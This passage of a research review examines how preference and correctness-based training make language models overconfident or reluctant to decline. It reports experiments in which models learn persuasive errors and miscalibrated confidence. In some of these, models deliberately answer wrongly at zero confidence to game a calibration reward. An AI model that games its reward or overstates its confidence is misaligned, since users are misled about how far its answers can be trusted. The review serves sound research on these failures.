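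People did accept more wrong outputs from these trained models, and the critique doesn't change that. The study is therefore decent evidence that optimising against a poor enough judge produces persuasive errors, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does so. The only later test of the set-up, the corrected rerun, found no such effect.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 often made things up more convincingly than earlier GPT models, for instance by using an authoritative tone or surrounding the error with accurate detail. This compares different generations of models, so the cause might be greater ability, training on approval, or both.

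### Confidence before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured how post-training affects a model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI tested the model on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and read its confidence from the token probabilities of the options A to D. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training, which included RLHF.

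The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried, so a loss of ability probably isn't the cause. Post-training also greatly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting false answers, so it didn't make the model less truthful on every measure. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the individual training steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward from the rest of post-training.

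Theory gives a reason to suspect the reward. Pretraining uses a proper loss, meaning one that a model minimises on average by giving its honest probabilities. If option A is right in 60% of cases like this one, the model does best by giving it 60%. Training for reward has a different optimum. When each nat of KL divergence costs β points of reward, the best possible policy is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

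Suppose the pretrained model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, the reward model scores A one point higher, and β is 0.5. Optimisation raises the odds on A from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, which is a probability of 92%. If the reward model's score adds no information about which answer is correct, A is still right only 60% of the time. The increase to 92% would be justified only if the reward model's preference were equally strong evidence that A is correct.

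Later work on public models fits this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests calibration in three models from the Mistral 7B family, checking whether the probabilities they give to the different possible meanings of an answer match their accuracy. The first is the base model. The second has had instruction fine-tuning, which, like pretraining, uses a proper loss. The third has had both instruction fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the miscalibration comes from preference training rather than instruction fine-tuning, though the evidence covers only one family of models from 2023.

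Somewhat newer models are also poorly calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error of 21.2% for GPT-4o, and of 25.2% on medical exam questions for a version of Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning and DPO. The paper's remedy suggests that post-training contributed to these errors, although the figures alone do not establish that it caused them. The remedy uses a pretrained model's confidence as a guide, without an answer key, and it reduced the errors to 7.0% and 5.4%, respectively. For GPT-4o, the guide was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from a different company.

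Overconfidence extended beyond GPT-4 and was still common in models released in 2024. It is harder to say whether it persists in the same form, because developers now also use a lot of RLVR, which can affect calibration differently.

### Reward models that favour stated confidence

If reward models favour answers that sound sure, training a model against them should also raise the confidence it states. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested for this preference in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is better. They made two copies of a response and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The prompt explained the scale.

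The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, and did so just as consistently for the worse response in each pair as for the better one. This preference is reasonable for a good response, since a right answer is more useful when given with high confidence. The copies were otherwise identical, so length, tone and correctness can't explain it. In another version of the test, Leng and colleagues attached low confidence to the better response and high confidence to the worse one, and the models chose the worse response far more often than they had without the confidence scores.

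To test whether this bias carries over into training, they used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They then measured stated confidence on six datasets, with and without a chain of thought. They write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their results Llama's calibration error fell in nine of the twelve comparisons with the model before PPO. For Mistral, most of the changes were under two percentage points.

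Rising accuracy explains some of the improvement in calibration. On GSM8K with a chain of thought, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence is the sum of the two, about 98% before training and nearly 100% after. Its calibration error would then have fallen because its accuracy rose much more than its confidence, which also increased slightly.

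Ordinary PPO did not directly optimise stated confidence, because the training prompts did not ask for it. In another run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for it, so the biased reward model scored the stated confidence along with the answer. Llama's calibration error then rose in nine of the twelve comparisons. On professional-knowledge questions with a chain of thought, it rose from 0.46 before training to 0.55, whereas ordinary PPO had lowered it to 0.43.

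The best evidence that the reward model was responsible comes from changing it. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned it to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, then trained Llama again on the same prompts. When Llama answered without a chain of thought, its calibration error was lower on all six datasets than with the original reward model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the error was 0.12 instead of 0.22, with accuracy at about 77% in both cases. But AUROC on that dataset rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, so although the model was less confident overall, its stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right.

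These experiments used numerical confidence scores, and reward models may treat hedging in ordinary prose differently. Judges have also changed since 2024, and many training pipelines now use a language model in place of human annotators. Wang and colleagues argue that this does not remove the problem. The reward then reflects one model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots and its preferences about language, and the model in training can learn to satisfy those preferences. Their survey reports no new measurements, so the direct evidence that reward models favour stated confidence still comes from models released in 2023 and 2024.

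## Does rewarding only correct answers make a model surer of its wrong ones?

An outcome reward does not depend on the model's confidence, so any effect on confidence must come from how training reaches high accuracy. Experimental results differ on the size and even the direction of that effect, partly because the experiments measure confidence in different ways.

### Token probabilities during training

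Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems. They rewarded only correct answers. They report that on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its positive calibration error, which counts only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

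Confidence here is calculated from token probabilities, not from anything the model stated. The published formula doesn't correct for length, but without a correction whole solutions would score far below 0.9, so the reported values are probably per-token averages. An average of 0.98 means that the model usually assigned high probability to each token it produced, which doesn't measure how likely its answer is to be right.

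On this reading, the model did become surer of its wrong answers. After training, 42.5% of its AIME 2024 answers were right and its mean confidence was 0.98. Even if its confidence in every right answer was 1, its confidence in the wrong ones must have averaged at least 0.965. Before training, its mean confidence was 0.88, so its confidence in wrong answers averaged at most about 0.88, assuming it was no more confident in them than in the right ones. This calculation is rough because the published figures are not fully consistent. With a mean confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 27.5%, the expected calibration error before training could not be below 0.605, but the paper reports 0.461. The confidence and calibration figures may come from different sets of answers.

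The change in positive calibration error is weaker evidence. The values 0.312 and 0.362 match the paper's averages over five benchmarks, while its values for AIME 2024 are 0.431 and 0.505. Both increases are modest and come from one training run. Ordinary calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248 on average, as accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. By definition, positive calibration error is one part of ordinary calibration error and cannot exceed it, yet after training the positive error was 0.362 and the ordinary error was 0.248. Ma and colleagues must have computed positive calibration error differently from their formula, perhaps by averaging only over the overconfident bins. In that case it could rise even if fewer answers were overconfident.

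### Stated confidence on familiar and unfamiliar questions

When Ma and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence instead, GRPO lowered the calibration error from 0.435 to 0.372. But AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so the stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Three other teams measured stated confidence before and after training that rewarded only correct answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) averaged results over three training runs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also tested their mathematics-trained models on questions outside mathematics, mainly factual ones and ones that require combining several facts.

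| Study | Model | Test questions | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 44% → 71% | 0.47 → 0.20 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 59% → 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Other subjects | 45% → 44% | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 56% → 67% | 0.42 → 0.32 |
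| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Other subjects | 51% → 47% | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 41% → 57% | 0.54 → 0.40 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Other subjects | 44% → 48% | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Mathematics | 33% → 59% | 0.63 → 0.35 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Other subjects | 46% → 40% | 0.44 → 0.53 |

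Calibration error on mathematics fell in every comparison, because accuracy rose closer to the model's already very high confidence. On other subjects it rose in every comparison, though only slightly for Qwen2.5-7B. For Lee and Lee's Qwen3-8B, average stated confidence on other subjects rose from about 85% to 95% while accuracy fell by four points (confidence is estimated here as accuracy plus calibration error, which assumes the model was overconfident throughout). This is the clearest sign of harm in these studies, because the model seems to have become more confident in general as it improved on the training subject.

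Rewarding only correct answers does not always worsen calibration. Fan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and tested it on mathematics, where its calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.47 for the untrained model. Training on mathematics and testing on programming also reduced the error. Accuracy rose in both cases, and their prompt told the model to list possible mistakes before stating its confidence, which may have helped.

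### Why confidence might rise

Ma and colleagues argue that the objective itself produces overconfidence. On a single problem, the expected reward is the total probability that the model gives to correct solutions. A model can therefore achieve the maximum of 1 by putting all its probability on one correct solution, or by dividing it evenly among fifty. The objective allows the model to concentrate on one solution but does not require it, which contradicts their proposition that every optimum is concentrated in this way. In the proof in their appendix, they acknowledge that any mixture of correct solutions is optimal.

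Concentration would also be harmless on the training problem itself, where full confidence is justified if the model is always right. To explain confident errors, Ma and colleagues add that a network's outputs change smoothly with its input, whereas the correct answer can change abruptly. A model that is certain about one problem may therefore stay certain about a near-copy with one number changed, and give the old answer. This is plausible, but they do not establish how far from the training problems such certainty extends.

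The cause must therefore lie in the course of training. A formula in Wang, Luo and colleagues' paper suggests one contributor. When a model chooses among options, the push on each option's logit (the raw score behind its probability) is

push = probability of the option × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a model writes correct solution A 40% of the time, correct solution B 10% of the time, and a wrong solution otherwise. The average reward is 0.5, so A gets a push of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and B gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Both gain at the expense of the wrong solution, and A gains more only because the model already samples it more often. Training keeps narrowing the model's output while the model still makes mistakes on the problem. Once every attempt is right, the push is zero and whatever mixture remains can persist.

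Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, studied a different kind of deterioration. They measured how often a right attempt had a higher average token probability than a wrong attempt at the same problem. In a Qwen2.5-Math model, this rate fell steadily during GRPO while accuracy improved. They prove that, to a first approximation, GRPO's update raises the average gap in log-probability between right and wrong attempts. But the average gap can grow without the ranking improving, because widening one right attempt's lead from 1 to 10 adds more to the average than moving another from 1 behind to 1 ahead. The proof therefore shows only that GRPO does not guarantee a better ranking. They suggest that the ranking got worse because GRPO overfits easy problems and makes both right and wrong attempts more probable.

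### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues also prove that there is a "gradient conflict" for an overconfident model, in which the update that improves accuracy points partly against the update that reduces calibration error. The proof assumes that average confidence on a question exceeds accuracy, that right attempts tend to be more confident than wrong ones, and that the calibration loss increases with confidence whenever confidence is too high. Making right attempts more likely then raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. The strength of the conflict is proportional to the covariance between correctness and confidence.

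However, the proof holds accuracy fixed when it computes the calibration update, even though confidence is supposed to match accuracy. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 on its right attempts and 0.8 on its wrong ones. At 40% accuracy, its average confidence is 0.84, which exceeds its accuracy by 0.44. If accuracy rises to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.86, but the gap shrinks to 0.26. When accuracy can change and the calibration loss is a squared error, the same algebra gives no conflict for an overconfident model. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so this kind of update can't raise average confidence faster than it raises accuracy. The theorem describes interference between two updates under one set-up, so it doesn't show that a model must give up accuracy to become calibrated.

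### Overconfidence caused by the algorithm

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traces one case of overconfidence to a single arithmetic step in GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to forecast partly random events. The reward was the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. A model maximises this reward on average by giving its honest estimate of the probability.

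The first task used synthetic data. Each of 10,000 questions belonged to one of 20 categories, and each category had its own hidden rate of positive outcomes. For each question, a minimal model forecast the chance of a positive outcome, between 1% and 99%. GRPO drove the forecast to 99% for every category with a rate above one half and to 1% for every category below it. Calibration error was 0.239 with GRPO. It was 0.005 with PPO, which compares each reward with a learned prediction of the reward, and 0.002 with RLOO, which compares each reward with the average reward of the other samples.

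In the second task, which used real laboratory data, Qwen3-4B forecast whether disabling a given gene would strongly affect a given trait of human cells. Calibration error was 0.292 with GRPO and no more than 0.040 with PPO or RLOO. Accuracy was practically the same for all three, since forecasts of 70% and 99% both count as a yes.

The cause was the step in which GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When Bereket and Leskovec removed it, GRPO's calibration error fell to 0.002 on the synthetic task and 0.036 on the gene task.

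For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and the model samples a group of two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The 70% forecast scores slightly better on log-likelihood.

| Outcome | Share of cases | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90%, no division | Advantage of 90%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 80% | −0.357 | −0.105 | +0.126 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 20% | −1.204 | −2.303 | −0.549 | −1 |
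| Average | | −0.526 | −0.545 | −0.009 | +0.6 |

When rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, the 90% forecast gains a little if the event happens and loses a lot if it doesn't. The rare large losses slightly outweigh the frequent small gains, so training nudges the model away from 90%. Rewards are more than four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, and dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so a gain and a loss count the same. Since gains are four times as frequent, training then pushes the forecast strongly upward until it can go no higher.

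In this case the proxy was sound and the algorithm was at fault. That explanation does not transfer directly to mathematics with a correctness reward, where the right and wrong attempts at a problem are in the same group and are divided by the same number. The division therefore changes how much the problem counts in training but not which attempts are reinforced. Removing the division does not keep confidence reliable either. Wang, Lou and colleagues left it out of their version of GRPO, and the ranking of right over wrong attempts still deteriorated. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also trained without it in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Of the eight reward functions they compared for overconfidence, rewarding only correctness still tended to produce the most overconfident models. With a correctness reward, the more basic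 fault is in the proxy, because it does not reward the model for matching its confidence to its accuracy. The algorithm and the starting model then influence which way confidence drifts.

### A reward for correctness and honest confidence

The most direct remedy is to put confidence into the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called RLCR, which asks the model to state a confidence c between 0 and 1 after its answer. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

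reward = z − (c − z)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero when c = p and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which still increases as its answers become more accurate. For example, a model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 if it reports 70%, 0.45 if it reports 50% and 0.40 if it reports 100%. If it finds a better method and raises its chance to 80%, reporting 80% gives an average reward of 0.64.

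The reward needs the correctness term. If it were only −(c − z)², a model that reported its true chance of being correct, p, would get −p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 0 or 1. The model could therefore get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward, its accuracy on the easiest problems in a large mathematics set was 0.03%, compared with 95% under a correctness reward.

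The weight on the squared error also matters. If it is doubled, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below a half. On such questions the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence, which earns zero. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found it in practice. On questions about short passages, some of which they had removed, the doubled penalty cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. With RLCR's equal weights, accuracy on each of these sets was within about two percentage points of that from correctness-only training.

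Replacing the squared error with a logarithm also creates an incentive to fail, because the penalty for uncertainty can exceed the reward for a right answer. Tan and colleagues calculate that a model then gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. In a toy prediction task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the logarithmic version quickly learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but left its accuracy at zero. The squared version reached 34.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.02.

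### Training confidence separately

In RLCR, a single reward applies to every token, so a badly chosen confidence lowers the reward for a good solution. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards the solution and the stated confidence separately. The solution's reward depends on whether it is correct, and the confidence's reward increases as it gets closer to a target. Each reward affects only the tokens in its own part of the response.

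The target is the average of the answer's own mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group. If two of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.625 for each right attempt and 0.125 for each wrong one. The group's share measures difficulty more reliably than a single mark does, and the individual mark teaches the model to tell good attempts from bad ones. Using only the group's share raised calibration error from 0.128 to 0.209, and using only individual marks lowered accuracy by about two points.

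DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, about the same as GRPO's 60.4%. Its calibration error was 0.128, much lower than the 0.372 for the GRPO model's stated confidence. Ma and colleagues compare DCPO with the untrained model, whose error was 0.435, but the comparison with GRPO is fairer.

DCPO's optimality theorem assumes a proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest probabilities), but DCPO scores confidence by its absolute distance from the target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not proper. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time and cannot tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. If the targets are about 0.8 for right attempts and 0.3 for wrong ones, the model minimises the average distance by always reporting 0.8. This may be one reason later results differ. In Wang, Luo and colleagues' rerun, DCPO's calibration error on mathematics was 0.12,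 compared with 0.32 for correctness-only training. In Fan and colleagues' rerun, its error was 0.22, slightly worse than GRPO's 0.20, though its accuracy was the highest of the existing methods.

Models also state very few different confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of responses sampled from three open models had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples, and by the push formula above, a value with a one-in-a-thousand probability gets almost no push even if it would be the best choice. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

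One remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It trains the model on examples spread evenly across confidence values, so that the model will sometimes state low confidence, which reinforcement learning can then reward. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones. Starting RLCR from this model instead of the original lowered calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and raised accuracy by about two points on both.

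Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, measures confidence from token probabilities instead of sampling a number. It reserves two tokens meaning "high" and "low", and the model's confidence is the probability of "high" divided by the combined probability of both. This value varies continuously, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust it directly toward a target like DCPO's. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts whose outcome differed from the model's confidence, on the theory that they carry more information. In one training run on mathematics, it reached 75.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.09, compared with 71.7% and 0.17 for GRPO. Most of the accuracy gain depends on the extra weighting, since without it accuracy was 72.1% and the calibration error was 0.12.

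In another comparison, they trained a model with plain GRPO and added a small separate predictor that estimated from the model's internal state whether its answer was right. The predictor had a calibration error of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.90. So the GRPO model's internal state still contained good information about its mistakes, at least on mathematics, but its output did not show it. Ma and colleagues had concluded from a similar test that GRPO distorts a model's internal representations, because their predictor reached an AUROC of only 0.58. But their predictor used only the probabilities of the top tokens, which contain much less information. Lee and Lee's external predictor for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.83 on mathematics but only 0.57 on other subjects.

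Wang, Lou and colleagues' method, CAPO, uses token probabilities rather than a stated confidence. It changes GRPO's advantages so that the training signal is strongest when a wrong attempt is more probable than a right one, and weakens once the right attempt is much more probable. It also ignores right answers that the original model would have found very improbable, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers that it would have found very probable, since they may be nearly right. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model's right attempts ranked above its wrong attempts at the same problem 79% of the time with CAPO and 54% with GRPO, at similar accuracy. This ranking helps to choose among several attempts but doesn't tell a user how likely any one answer is to be right, so CAPO's results aren't comparable with the other methods' calibration errors.

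### Whether calibration still costs accuracy

RLCR provides the best evidence on the trade-off, because four teams have compared it with correctness-only training on mathematics. All the calibration errors below are for stated confidence.

| Study | Model | Accuracy, correctness only → RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 |
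| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |

RLCR usually lowers accuracy, but the effect ranges from a gain to a seven-point loss, depending on the model and the training settings. The measured difference also depends on the prompt. Ma and colleagues put RLCR about four points behind GRPO and attribute the gap to the gradient conflict. However, their GRPO model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, and RLCR is less than one point behind the second score.

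The derivation does not imply a permanent trade-off between accuracy and calibration, since the same behaviour maximises both under RLCR's reward. The losses therefore seem to come from noisy or interfering updates, which better training can reduce. DCPO, CREDO and RLCR with CalibSFT all matched or exceeded the accuracy of correctness-only training in their developers' own tests on mathematics. Lee and Lee's RL-ARC, which also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning and penalises that confidence when the answer is wrong, recovered more than half of the Llama model's loss. Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and only RLCR and DCPO have been rerun by another of these teams.

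Calibration on unfamiliar subjects has improved less. On Lee and Lee's tests outside mathematics, RL-ARC reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.48 under correctness-only training to 0.17, but the model's AUROC was only 0.69. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's stated confidence still ranked the wrong one higher nearly a third of the time.

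## Does training on correctness make models answer when they should decline?

A user who sees "30% sure" beside an answer still has to decide whether to use it. The model could decline to answer instead, but training that rewards only correct answers does not reward declining.

### When a guess pays

Guessing never loses when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a right answer scores 1 but an error costs L points, the average score of an answer with probability p of being right is

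p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). C. K. Chow published a version of this rule in 1970.

For L = 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 on average, which is more than the 0 for declining. At 60%, the average is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so declining is better. A scheme that gives 0.75 points for "I don't know" and none for an error has the same threshold.

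Without a penalty for wrong answers, GRPO discourages a model from declining to answer problems it sometimes solves. If any attempt in a group is right, "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer and becomes less likely. If no attempt is right, the group doesn't change the model, so training never encourages declining.

Most training sets contain only problems with answers, so any effect on unanswerable questions must come from generalisation. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured strong generalisation in a logic task where the model judges whether a statement follows from given facts. Before reinforcement learning, an update on problems that shared the same correct verdict moved the model's verdict on the other problems by almost the same amount, as if all of them shared a single bias. That task did not involve abstention, but the choice between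 answering and declining may well behave similarly.

### Why pretrained models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose a theory of hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. The incentive to guess is central to the theory. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that pretraining makes these errors likely and that the way developers grade models makes them persist.

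The part about pretraining is a set of theorems. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test if an examiner counts a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). Kalai and colleagues prove that

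error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (valid texts ÷ possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities. For birthdays, the ratio of valid texts to errors is also small, since each person has 364 wrong dates. A model that misclassifies 10% of the test items must therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

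Another theorem covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. On these facts, a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom miss national capitals, which the training data repeat many times. The exact bound subtracts a few corrections. The largest is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1.5 with a hundred million.

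These results hold even if the training data contain no errors and plenty of "I don't know" responses. They don't show that hallucination is inevitable, however. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and it escapes the bound because its δ is large. Post-training could in principle move a model in that direction. (Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a form of calibration, but it is a much weaker condition than a match between stated confidence and accuracy.)

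### Grading that rewards guesses

To explain why post-training hasn't solved the problem, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations from four leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even its grading scale may score a fair answer with factual errors above an admission of uncertainty. Developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by such scores, so a method that reduces errors by making a model decline more often appears to make the model worse. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gives slightly more correct answers than GPT-5-mini but makes over three times as many errors.

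This is good evidence about grading rules, but it doesn't measure how much those rules shape models. The argument is more direct for RLVR, because the same rule is the training reward.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for an error in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They want developers to change the main benchmarks this way, because these would easily outweigh a separate hallucination benchmark. They tried the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and declined if they were inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this check lowered every model's score, and Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a rule equivalent to L = 1, the check raised every score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

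The penalty itself explains most of this reversal. With L = 1 and no mention of the penalty in the question, the check still raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty in the question also lets a model adjust to the stakes. GPT-5 without the check scored 0.05 when the penalty was hidden and 0.18 when it was stated. This adjustment was far too small at L = 3 and L = 9, where all four models without the check scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

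Other results are less encouraging for open rubrics. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that wrong answers to mathematics, medical and science questions could lose up to 100 points. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, despite error rates above 10%. Models may find it easier to detect that they lack one of SimpleQA's obscure facts than to detect a flaw in their own reasoning. A stated penalty seems to have little effect on a model that hasn't learned to act on it.

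*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this diagnosis entirely, arguing that incentives can change only the style of what a language model writes, because it must always produce a next token and has no internal mechanism for withholding an answer. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely, as the experiments below show. The objection is more persuasive as a doubt about whether models can tell when to decline. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that grading answers only as right, wrong or declined leaves no room for hedged answers such as "I would guess".

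### Mathematics problems with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the most direct experiment on RLVR and abstention, in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of DeepScaleR's 40,307 competition problems to make them unanswerable. It could delete a key condition, make one ambiguous, add an unrealistic condition, ask about an object that the problem never mentions, or delete the question. For example, a problem about subsets of {1, 2, 3, …, 2015} became one about subsets of "some positive integers". The model could also leave a problem alone if no change would be plausible.

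Two of the researchers checked 300 samples by hand and judged 87% of o3-mini's rewrites to be properly unanswerable, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. Their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect), which shows how hard it is to tell that a competition problem has no answer. For the test, they used 246 human-verified problems.

The researchers trained four open models with PPO: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On answerable problems, the right answer earned a reward of 1, while refusals and wrong answers earned 0. On unanswerable problems, only a refusal earned 1.

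Standard training, which included no unanswerable problems, lowered refusal rates in all four models. On UMWP, a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 0.30 to 0.08. According to the abstract, refusal rates can fall by more than 80%. The models' average refusal rates were already between 0 and 0.2 before training, so they could not fall far in absolute terms. The count also includes only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so a response that pointed out the flaw in other words did not count as a refusal.

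Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training data with unanswerable problems. The table compares the two kinds of training. The last column is the unweighted average of the results on the five sets of answerable problems, which include GSM8K and AMC23.

| Model | Refusals on the verified test, standard → mixed | GSM8K accuracy | AMC23 accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
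| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.49 → 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.34 → 0.32 |

They call the loss in accuracy "minimal", which is fair for MATH-500, where three of the four models lost nothing. But the share of GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve rose from 10% to 15%, so "minimal" understates the loss there. The seven-point loss on AMC23 is larger but is weaker evidence, because that set has only 40 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost ten points on AMC23 although it had hardly learned to refuse, so part of these losses may be due to noise or to training on fewer ordinary problems. The accuracy figures also don't separate new wrong answers from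 new refusals, which users would probably mind less.

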